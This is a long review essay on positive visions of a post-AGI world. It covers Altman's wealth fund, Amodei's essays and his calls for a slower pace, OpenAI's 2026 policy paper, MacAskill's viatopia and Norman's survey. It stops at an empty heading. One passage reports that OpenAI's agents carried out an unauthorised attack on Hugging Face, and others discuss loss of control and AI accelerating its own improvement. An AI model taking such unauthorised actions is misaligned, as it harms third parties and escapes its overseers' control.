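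This is arguably a serious defect, because his answers depend on the questions he sets aside. In a plastic world, technology can change what people want, so whoever controls that technology could make them content with any life, including one that mainly suits the people in charge. Purposes that come from traditions and communities survive only if something protects those communities. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* objects that the book leaves out non-human minds, and MacAskill says nobody has worked out how humans should live with such minds. Danaher at least accepted achievability as part of the task. His definition of a utopia, quoted in Synapse Analytics' *Automation of Labor*, begins by calling it a "prospectively achievable scheme" of social and political improvement.

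The case for Bostrom's approach is that one book can't do everything, and that people who design institutions need to know what those institutions are for. He agrees that most effort should go into reaching a good future safely, but thinks somebody should ask what that future would contain. He hopes that people in an AI company, a government or some worldwide process will read the book before they make large decisions about the future. They could learn from it, for example, that a government payment to everyone could solve a loss of income after automation but not the loss of being needed.

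*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns this kind of reasoning about purpose into a specific policy. It warns that a universal basic income could leave a "meaning vacuum", and proposes using the gains from AI to guarantee people jobs that society needs but markets undervalue. But a job guarantee addresses only shallow redundancy, because in a solved world machines would do those jobs better too.

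The division of labour is reasonable in principle, but Bostrom doesn't make it easy for others to continue his work. Hammerton complains that Bostrom opens the book by saying that civilisation will soon face important choices, but never explains how his discussion bears on them. A designer choosing between protecting traditions and maximising pleasure gets a good list of what is at stake, but no way to rank the items.

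Bostrom briefly suggests utopia-free zones, where no machine would rescue a climber who fell, and the climber could die. Alexander liked this idea more than anything else in the book and was sorry that Bostrom didn't pursue it. He asks what should happen if a dying climber changes their mind and calls for help, and whether it should be legal to enter a zone without a safe word. Karnofsky's waiting room, with its pass code for leaving a world, raises the same problem. Somebody would have to set rules on who may enter, when rescuers may step in and whether parents may bring their children. Alexander suggests that arguing about such rules could give people a purpose, because political questions would remain open after technology had solved the material ones.

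## Essays by AI company leaders, 2021 to 2026

Three years before *Deep Utopia*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about how a country might share the wealth that AI creates and proposed a tax rate.

### Altman's national fund

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (March 2021), Altman predicted that software would do more and more of the work people now do, and that power would shift further from labour to capital. He thought most people would end up worse off than they were if policy didn't adapt.

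"Moore's Law for Everything", Sam Altman's 2021 essay, is named after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Altman hoped AI would make other things cheaper similarly, because labour accounts for much of what they cost. If robots built by other robots can put up a house, building it costs little more than renting the robots. But robots can't make more land, and the companies that run them would still have owners. Altman expected land and companies to hold most of the value in such an economy, so he wanted to tax both.

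Each year, companies above a certain size would give his American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash, not counting buildings. The fund would distribute the shares and the cash to every citizen over 18. Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade, and his assumptions do lead to roughly that figure:

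1. In 2021, American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion, or $80 trillion together.
2. Both double in ten years, to $160 trillion.
3. The tax makes these assets less attractive to own, so their value drops by 15%, to $136 trillion.
4. A 2.5% tax on $136 trillion raises $3.4 trillion a year.
5. Dividing that among 250 million adults gives $13,600 each.

Half of this $13,600 payment depends on the doubling, since the same tax would have paid $6,800 at 2021 values. About $8,500 of the $13,600 would arrive as shares and $5,100 as cash, so someone who needed the whole payment for rent would have to sell shares every year.

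Altman specified what to tax, how much and who would get the money, which is more than most positive visions do. He also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax, so that voters couldn't keep raising their own payments. But the fund would pay only Americans, while AI developed in the United States could replace workers in any country. Altman thought people who owned part of the economy would want it to succeed, but they could also be reluctant to support a safety rule that lowered share prices. Any scheme of this kind has that problem, including the citizen's dividend in the 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

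### Why Amodei wrote about the benefits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described how the world might look five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI arrives. Before the essay, he had talked mostly about AI's risks.

He gave several reasons for this. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas deliberate action could change the risks. He also thought that companies sound like propagandists when they praise AI, and that uploaded minds and space travel put most people off. He disliked leaders who talk like prophets. But he wrote that fear isn't enough to motivate people, who also need something to fight for.

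The essay's stated purpose is therefore mainly to persuade. Amodei also called it a starting prompt for a group of experts who could write a better version, a purpose closer to design. His worry about propaganda applies to his own essay, since Anthropic sells the kind of system he expects to cure diseases.

### Powerful AI and its limits

Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise, and uses "powerful AI" instead. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would, spend days or weeks on a task without supervision, and direct laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, working separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

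Such a country couldn't do everything at once. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds to production, and Amodei asks the same about extra intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He lists five things that could hold intelligence back in the same way:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
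- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, set absolute limits.

Over time, AI may make it possible to get around some of these limits, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. Amodei therefore expects more than a small effect, but not an overnight transformation. Readers can use this framework to ask which limit would slow each of the changes he predicts.

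### The compressed 21st century

Amodei starts with biology, a field he once worked in. He argues that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He imagines an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, telling people or robots how to run them, and inventing new methods, whereas many biologists doubt that AI can do much more than analyse existing data.

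He then estimates how much difference this would make. Perhaps half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools or techniques such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Amodei thinks these discoveries depend more on talent than on money or waiting, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries are also independent of each other, so separate teams could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that millions of AI scientists could make them at least ten times as fast. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

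Amodei doesn't expect 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too much would have to work the first time. He says many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit, so more effective drugs could be tested faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks a year per drug would fit his timetable.

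The argument is weakest where it infers talent from repeated success. A scientist who has made one great discovery also gets money, equipment and the best students, which would help with the next one. The CRISPR delay shows only that someone could have made that discovery sooner, not how many other discoveries are waiting. Amodei acknowledges that the tenfold figure is a guess, but a reader who prefers threefold can apply the same argument and get 15 to 30 years.

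Amodei's list includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's and doubling the human lifespan to 150. He defends the lifespan prediction partly by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century. As he acknowledges, much of that rise came from saving children. A child who survives an infection and dies at 80 raises the average without ageing any more slowly, so the trend is weak evidence that people can reach 150.

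### Healthier minds and richer countries

Amodei expects similar progress in neuroscience through new drugs, ways to measure and alter the activity of individual neurons, better computer models of the brain, and improved therapy. He thinks these could cure or prevent most mental illness. They might also help with everyday problems such as anger and poor concentration, and make moments of love, beauty or inspiration more common. Pearce wanted something similar in 1995, but he also proposed abolishing suffering and redesigning wild animals, which Amodei does not. Amodei also suggests an AI coach that studies people's interactions and helps them improve, but he doesn't discuss who would own what it learned.

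He is less confident about poverty, because economies depend on people and institutions that intelligence can't easily change. Corruption keeps countries poor, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy to an AI. He hopes about half of the health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology.

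Amodei says 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. From his starting point of about $2,000, income would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure in 2024 was around $13,000, so the region would come close only at the end of his range. His claim also leaves out population growth of about 2.5% a year, which would reduce the ten-year figure to a little under $10,000. That would still be an extraordinary improvement, but 20% is twice the growth rate that the fastest East Asian economies sustained.

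The essay does address how the benefits are distributed between countries, and Amodei writes that leaving the poor behind would be a terrible moral failure. He says AI companies, governments and charities should prevent this together, but not what each should contribute. He also worries that some people will refuse the new technologies and fall further behind. He rejects coercion and hopes better public understanding will be enough.

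### A coalition of democracies

Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace, because it helps both sides in a conflict and gives autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same offer.

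Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War. Unlike most positive visions, his has a theory of transition, with a first step that governments could take now. But several things would have to go right:

- The coalition has to turn a lead that may be temporary into a lasting one.
- Its rivals have to wait. A government that expects to become militarily helpless has a reason to sabotage the coalition's data centres or start a war while it still can.
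- The coalition has to keep control of AI that it is building in a hurry.
- Its own governments have to remain democratic while they hold more military power than any state has ever had.

Max Tegmark attacked the third condition within days, in a post called "The Hopium Wars". He argued that nobody knows how to control such systems, so a race to build them would end badly for whoever won, and he preferred tool AI with binding safety standards. Amodei concedes that the strategy is very difficult and needs "extraordinarily wise decisions", but he regards AI-powered authoritarianism as too terrible to accept. In 2024 he didn't say how the coalition would vote, who could admit or expel a member, or what would happen if an elected leader turned its weapons on domestic opponents.

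Amodei suggests that, within countries, AI could help judges decide similar cases alike, watch for police violations of rights, find common ground between citizens, and help dissidents organise against dictators. Tools for dissidents would have to work on networks that the dictator controls. His most practical idea, which a city could try without superintelligence, is an AI that gets each person everything the law entitles them to, from health benefits to building permits. Amodei calls the ideas in this part of the essay "somewhat vague" and perhaps unrealistically utopian.

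### Work after powerful AI

On meaning, Amodei says most people already enjoy things they aren't the best at. He might spend a day trying to bike up a mountain faster, and doesn't mind that someone else is much better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on difficult projects. His answer covers much of what Bostrom calls artificial purpose, but it doesn't address the loss of being needed.

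He finds the economic question harder. He expects comparative advantage to keep people employed at first, since they can do the work where they are least far behind AI. If AI does 90% of a job, a person doing the other 10% becomes much more productive, and demand for that 10% may grow. Even if AI is better at everything, people can still earn money from tasks that remain expensive for AI to do. In the long run, he expects AI to become so good and so cheap that comparative advantage no longer keeps people employed.

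Amodei doesn't know what should replace wages. He thinks a large universal basic income might be part of the answer. Another possibility is an economy run by AI systems, which would decide what to reward people for, based ultimately on human values. He also mentions Whuffie, a reputation-based currency in a Cory Doctorow novel. In the AI-run economy, AI systems would set each person's income, whereas Altman's fund would give everyone the same amount by right. Amodei doesn't say whether people could appeal the systems' decisions.

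Amodei's essay is a partial exception to the 2026 survey's complaint that company leaders avoid questions of power and government. It has long sections on governance and poverty and a shorter one on work. He is most confident about medical benefits, which hardly anyone would oppose, and he supports those predictions with a mechanism and a rough calculation. He admits that he has no clear answers about work.

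### Gentle and personal superintelligence

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) opens by claiming that the take-off towards superintelligence has already begun and has so far been less strange than people expected. He predicted systems that could produce new insights in 2026 and, perhaps in 2027, robots that could do real-world tasks. He expected intelligence and energy to become extremely abundant in the 2030s, but thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

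Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get rich fast enough to consider policies it never could before. He didn't say which policies he meant or repeat the tax he proposed in 2021. To reach a good outcome, he proposed first solving alignment, so that AI does what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He wanted users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society. He didn't say who would certify that alignment was solved, or what would stop a company from starting the second step early.

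Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Sam Altman for writing his "gentle singularity" essay, but accused him of reassuring people when the default outcome is "for everything to be not fine". Maxwell Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, called it typical of Altman to promote AGI while playing down its arrival. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, comparing many of Altman's statements to a teenager's first science-fiction novel and criticizing him for treating AI as all upside. A friendlier newsletter, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, still described the essay as meant to persuade as well as inform.

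In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter called "Personal Superintelligence". He said some rivals, whom he did not name, wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole. Meta, he wrote, would instead give everyone a superintelligence that helped them pursue their own goals, create things and become better friends. It would know them deeply, partly through glasses that could pick up what they saw and heard.

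Zuckerberg would let individuals choose their own goals, which answers the fear that one company's idea of a good life will govern everyone. But Meta sells smart glasses and earns most of its money from advertising, so it has an interest in what people look at and for how long. The letter does not give the assistant a duty to act in its user's interest, like the fiduciary duty that came out of the Future of Life Institute's 2019 summit. Zuckerberg also does not explain how people would earn a living. If everybody has a superintelligence, employers will have one too, and they may not need human workers. He does acknowledge new safety concerns and writes that Meta will have to be careful about which models it releases openly.

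### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI returned to the question of how to distribute AI's gains with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper for American policymakers. The paper calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or reject them through the democratic process. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* counts more than two dozen proposals. According to The Decoder, they include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on corporate earnings from AI, and trials of a four-day week without a pay cut. The paper also treats access to AI as necessary for taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity.

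The most ambitious idea is a Public Wealth Fund. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the fund would be nationally managed, invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens, and AI companies would help provide the initial money. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomes the idea because wealth will increasingly go to those who "own the robots".

Altman's 2021 plan would have given citizens the shares directly. A national fund would instead hold them on citizens' behalf, so somebody would have to decide how it voted at shareholders' meetings and when it could sell. The government might also earn more when the AI companies it regulated grew. Norway's oil fund has handled some of these problems for decades by investing only abroad, which wouldn't work for a fund meant to give Americans a stake in their own AI industry.

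OpenAI also proposed safety institutions, which *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* lists as audits, incident reports, monitoring after release and plans for containing a dangerous model. The paper describes these as a real change, because OpenAI no longer writes as if developers could finish safety work before releasing a model.

Other readers doubted OpenAI's motives or its seriousness. Gizmodo called the vision vague, and *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* mocked the paper as a handout for lobbyists, but Fortune said it read more like a warning than corporate positioning. Brave New Coin reports that Altman told Axios some of the ideas would be good and some bad. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing whom to fund, with grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. Funding this work is a way to develop the ideas, but it also lets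 OpenAI, which has a large stake in the result, choose which critics to fund.

On June 8, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a shorter note, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compare AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s, when pumps and refrigerators relieved people of hard daily work, and they acknowledge that many of the benefits spread unevenly. Most American farms had no mains electricity until after 1935, when the federal government began lending money to build the lines, so the example supports public investment at least as well as it supports faster innovation.

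Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI write that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous (quoted in Manton Reece, 2026). TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* lists their goals as an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. The first goal fits awkwardly with their warning about full automation. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that they now describe people and AI doing research together by March 2028, whereas OpenAI had earlier aimed for a fully autonomous researcher. Altman and Pachocki also call for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

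TechRadar points out that OpenAI filed confidentially to go public on the same day, which made the note look like public relations. The timing is a good reason to be suspicious of the note's generous tone, but a weaker reason to doubt what it says about the international body, which could one day make OpenAI less profitable.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

Amodei's tone changed more than Altman's. On January 26, 2026, he published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word companion to his earlier essay. In it, he presented the earlier essay's "country of geniuses" as a threat, asking the reader to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), his remedies included a written constitution of values for training AI models, constant monitoring, and laws requiring companies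 to be open about their safety practices.

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz read it partly as a "positioning statement" by a company competing for the same trillions of dollars that Amodei described as a trap. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz agreed with much of the essay but thought Amodei asked for too little and caricatured people who were more worried than he was. Mowshowitz also objected to its hostile framing towards China, although he supported limits on chip exports. Amodei argued that stopping wasn't realistic because others would build the technology anyway.

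Amodei went further later that year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how well AI could find weaknesses in computer systems. He argues that laws requiring openness are no longer enough. He wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could then block a model's release, but only on those grounds.

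The essay also fills some of the gaps in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei now wants to slow job losses with wage insurance, which would make up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, and with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would pay for a basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, though he names no rate. Members of the democratic coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and protect civil liberties. Courts or a legal panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. Anyone facing government legal action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. These are recognisable institutions, and the last two would limit the governments that his 2024 strategy relied on.

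In September Amodei asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He still begins with the benefits of AI, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can cure most major diseases in a decade, slowing it down means more deaths. He nonetheless concluded that safety work needed time to catch up. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two main reasons. AI was increasingly able to help build better AI, which could outrun human understanding, and in July OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

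His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators continuing access to their work. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked development. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states where they could verify compliance.

This is in obvious tension with his 2024 position, when he wanted the democratic coalition to scale up quickly. Alberto suggests in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the two can be reconciled, because China may be too far behind for American companies to lose their lead by slowing down. On that view, a lead is useful partly because it lets whoever holds it slow down without being overtaken. But a rival that is catching up has little reason to help preserve that lead.

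Amodei later published a second part, and Mowshowitz (2026) replied to it in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's principles for legislation include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei still felt obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he mostly asserted, rather than argued, that things would go well if everyone did their jobs. For Mowshowitz, at least, the hopeful opening made the proposals less persuasive.

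### Who can tell the companies to stop?

Altman and Amodei both say they don't want their companies to decide everything. Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of advanced AI. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one possible check, and says the industry should go further. The evaluators he proposes could see problems inside a company, but they would not necessarily have the power to stop them.

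Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, centres his criticism on this. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, amid talk of a $30 trillion market. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Amodei had compared evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties.

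Amodei responds to such charges by saying that Anthropic has called for regulation even when people accused it of exaggerating or of trying to capture the regulators. He also rejects the idea that AI merely needs better marketing, because he thinks the public is right to be worried. Karpf's objection that there is no penalty applies to the voluntary first step, but not to Amodei's proposed aviation-style regulator, because a government that can block a release can cost a company a great deal of money.

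Replacing that step with law requires a government willing to act. The companies had left the hardest decisions to governments, but the two that mattered most, those of the United States and China, showed little interest in slowing down. Alberto reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and keep it out of AI governance.

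## Viatopia and the 2026 survey of competing visions

In an essay that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill proposed aiming for "viatopia" (meaning "by way of this place"), an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. To argue that society needs some idea of where it is going, he used the choice between getting the cures that AI might bring sooner and allowing more time for safety work. Amodei had to weigh the same choice eight months later, when he asked the industry to slow down.

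### The case against utopias and against fixing one problem at a time

MacAskill defines utopianism as working out the ideal end state for society and aiming for it. He thinks it has a bad record, even apart from the atrocities committed in its name, because later generations find earlier utopias repellent. That argument is weaker against the wealth and knowledge on his own list of goals, because people who change their minds about the good life will usually still find both useful as means to it.

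Protopianism is the opposite view, that society should fix its most urgent problems one by one without aiming at an end state. The name comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly. Decades earlier, the philosopher Karl Popper called a similar approach "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which only takes small steps upward, so it will reach the top of a nearby hill but never cross a valley to climb a higher one.

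MacAskill likes a lot about protopianism, but he thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive at once. Society could speed up AI to cure diseases and create wealth, or slow down and invest in wisdom, security and cooperation. Both choices address urgent problems, so a rule to start with the most urgent one doesn't decide between them. MacAskill worries that the rule would favour quick wins over long-term benefits.

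A protopian could reply that governments already rank very different problems without a theory of the ideal future, as when they divide a budget between hospitals and defence. The two views differ more clearly over decisions about things that aren't yet a problem for anyone. For example, no one today suffers from the lack of a rule about who owns other star systems, but the first country or company to reach them might keep them indefinitely.

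### Why survival might not be enough

This matters mainly if avoiding disaster doesn't guarantee a good future. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that it doesn't. They separate the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does, and suggest that a surviving civilisation might achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future.

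Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving and would achieve 10% of the possible value if it did. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the maximum. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%. If the threats remained, doubling the value a surviving civilisation achieves would raise it to 16%, and achieving all of the possible value would raise it to 80%.

*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) reports the second essay's argument that the best future is a very narrow target. One reason is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so doing badly on one greatly reduces the total. With five such factors, a civilisation that got each half right would achieve only about 3% of the possible value. For instance, a rich, free and peaceful society could lose most of its value by mistreating the digital minds that did its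 work.

The 10% figure is a judgment that depends on how one measures value. Someone who thinks a good life for everybody is close to the best possible outcome would put the figure much higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse criticise one such view, which they call "easygoing liberalism". It holds that a future with ten times today's population, all richer and freer than people in rich countries are now, would be mostly great.

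In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests what people could do about the problem. Much of his advice is to keep options open by preventing an autocracy after AGI and delaying events that might commit civilisation to one path. He presents these ideas as a proof of concept and warns that some may conflict with reducing the risk of extinction.

### What a viatopia would contain

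MacAskill gives an exact definition in a footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of his January essay. A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He defines a best feasible outcome as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome scores 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90 and a 40% chance of ending at zero would have an expected value of 54, so it would count as a viatopia despite the risk of failure.

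The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. Since nobody can consult such an observer, the definition can't tell a parliament whether its country has arrived. MacAskill therefore also describes what a viatopia might look like, borrowing an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that help a society whatever future its members are aiming for:

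- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

A society also has to be able to choose its direction. MacAskill wants it to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and make decisions that help people get what they value. These arrangements should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional, and it sets out aims without specifying the institutions to achieve them. Someone who wanted to prevent war, for example, would still have to choose between options such as an alliance, an inspection treaty and a world court.

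The long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted earlier, is one possible viatopia. In it, humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe, then debates what a good life is before taking irreversible steps such as spreading to other stars. MacAskill once wrote that this debate could be worth spending many centuries on. He now thinks it might not take long, because superintelligence could do much of the thinking. Nozick's framework of voluntary communities is another candidate.

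MacAskill left the concrete details to later essays but gave some in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026). He wants power to be widely distributed. He argues that a single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, and that the people who rise to absolute power tend to be worse than average. Such rulers would also be less likely to improve their views, because people reflect better when others can push back.

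He compares the task to the American Constitutional Convention, which he says locked in a way of deliberating and experimenting without locking in an outcome. The comparison is also a warning, because the delegates of 1787 wrote protections for slavery into the constitution, and it took a civil war to remove them.

### Could markets and elections do the job?

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the legal scholar Salib argue that existing kinds of institution can handle the far future if people adapt them. Markets gather knowledge that no planner has, since prices reflect what millions of people want and can supply. When markets fail, democratic governments can break up monopolies, tax or penalise harm to third parties, and redistribute income. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly predicted that it would collapse, because he didn't foresee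 how liberal institutions would respond. Goldstein and Salib suspect that people who worry about the far future are making the same mistake.

Their argument relies partly on theorems showing that, without market failures, competitive markets reach a result in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world where one person owns nearly everything can meet that condition. The argument therefore also depends heavily on redistribution, which requires governments that can tax whoever owns the AI.

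Goldstein and Salib expect voters to insist on this. Even if one private company owned all the AI labour, they say, a majority could vote to seize its wealth. They also discuss the fear that a state living on AI taxes would stop caring about its citizens, as some oil states have. They reply that those states own the oil, whereas citizens would own the AI and the government would need their cooperation. This is a good reason to expect a democracy to share the wealth, but a weaker reason to expect a country to remain a democracy if its army and civil service consist of AI systems.

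Goldstein and Salib are more specific than MacAskill about voting rights for AI systems. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest rules against this that a constitution could contain. AI systems that merely serve a particular person would be denied the vote. For those with goals of their own, the law could cap their combined share of the vote or limit how fast they reproduce.

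Goldstein and Salib allow that liberalism may be one kind of viatopia, but they object to the 50% threshold. Suppose a small group with good values could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, while keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. Counting failure as zero, the coup has an expected value of only 10%, yet it offers the only chance of a viatopia. MacAskill could answer that people should choose the option with the higher expected value, because his definition doesn't require them to maximise their chance of reaching the threshold, but then the threshold wouldn't affect their decision.

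They also doubt that a long reflection could remain liberal. At 3% annual growth, the economy would become more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to think for two centuries before any radical change would have to stop even modest growth. If an AI system did the thinking in an hour instead, people would have to decide what to do if they disliked its conclusion. Forcing them to accept it would be illiberal, and the AI system might fail to persuade them.

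### Shared values and permanent rules

Viatopia also assumes that people can deliberate together about where to go. One reader of the Forethought newsletter objected to MacAskill's use of "we", arguing that if people could discuss this productively, they would already have done so, and that hoping for a consensus is itself utopian.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that liberal societies have already been reflecting for centuries, as people argue, vote, trade and change their minds. On this view, people arrive at shared values through a long history nobody designed, and it isn't clear what planned reflection would add. MacAskill could reply that this history also produced confident support for slavery, and that superintelligence may leave less time to correct the next mistake.

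A further difficulty is that keeping options open may require a lasting rule against fixing the future permanently. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* offers constitutions as a partial solution, since people can amend them if enough of them agree. But a rule that is easy to amend gives little protection, so it would have to be so hard to amend that it is permanent in practice. MacAskill's own list has this tension, because he wants both open options and arrangements that nobody can easily overturn.

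### Five kinds of vision

Ben Norman posted his survey of competing visions on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. He sorts positive visions into five clusters, which he treats as ingredients people can combine. Nearly all his material comes from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, and he says religious and non-Western visions are missing. He also leaves out visions in which humanity gives way entirely to AI successors, because people disagree about whether those are positive.

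#### Abundance that makes cooperation pay

If AI makes the world a hundred times richer, a country with a tenth of the total will have ten times what the whole world has today. It could fight to double its share, but the extra wealth would matter less than what it already had, and it could lose everything in a war. AI agents could also make agreements easier to reach, as Laine and Hinder hoped, while better defences could make attacks unprofitable. Eric Drexler calls this kind of future "Paretotopia", the name Dafoe suggested in his footnote.

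The argument assumes that people care more about how much they have than about how they rank. Status stays scarce however rich the world becomes, and so does a holy site that two groups claim. A ruler who values the thousandth galaxy as much as the first also has no reason to stop expanding. Norman grants that such a ruler might prefer trade to war for a while, but would eventually want the space that other people live in.

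Easy bargaining doesn't make the results fair either, since whoever starts with the most can use that advantage to keep it. The greatest weakness is still that a final struggle for power could come before the abundance does.

#### Liberal pluralism with exit rights

Liberal pluralists want to stop anyone, including a superintelligence that is certain it has found the right values, from imposing a way of life on others. Their main safeguard is the right to leave. A community that treats its members badly will lose them if they have somewhere to go and nobody can stop them from leaving.

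That is a large assumption when some actors are vastly more capable than others. Exit rights need an enforcer that nobody can leave, a problem Karnofsky's waiting room also had. Norman adds that Nozick's framework doesn't cover digital minds that a developer could design never to want to leave, however badly their lives are going. To prevent this, the enforcer would need the power to decide which kinds of mind anyone may create. Variety could also disappear without coercion if a few ways of life outcompeted the others.

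#### Waypoint futures

Viatopia and the long reflection both belong in this cluster. In both, people avoid permanent choices until they know enough to make them well, which is sensible if what they learn is worth more than what they lose by waiting.

But a society has to be safe before it can reflect at leisure. Becoming safe would probably require large and irreversible decisions about world government, AI and the settlement of space, which are the decisions people wanted to reflect on first. Norman also asks who would decide when the reflection was finished. A body with that power could close the debate when its own side was winning, or prolong it to stay in office.

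#### Bargains with AI successors

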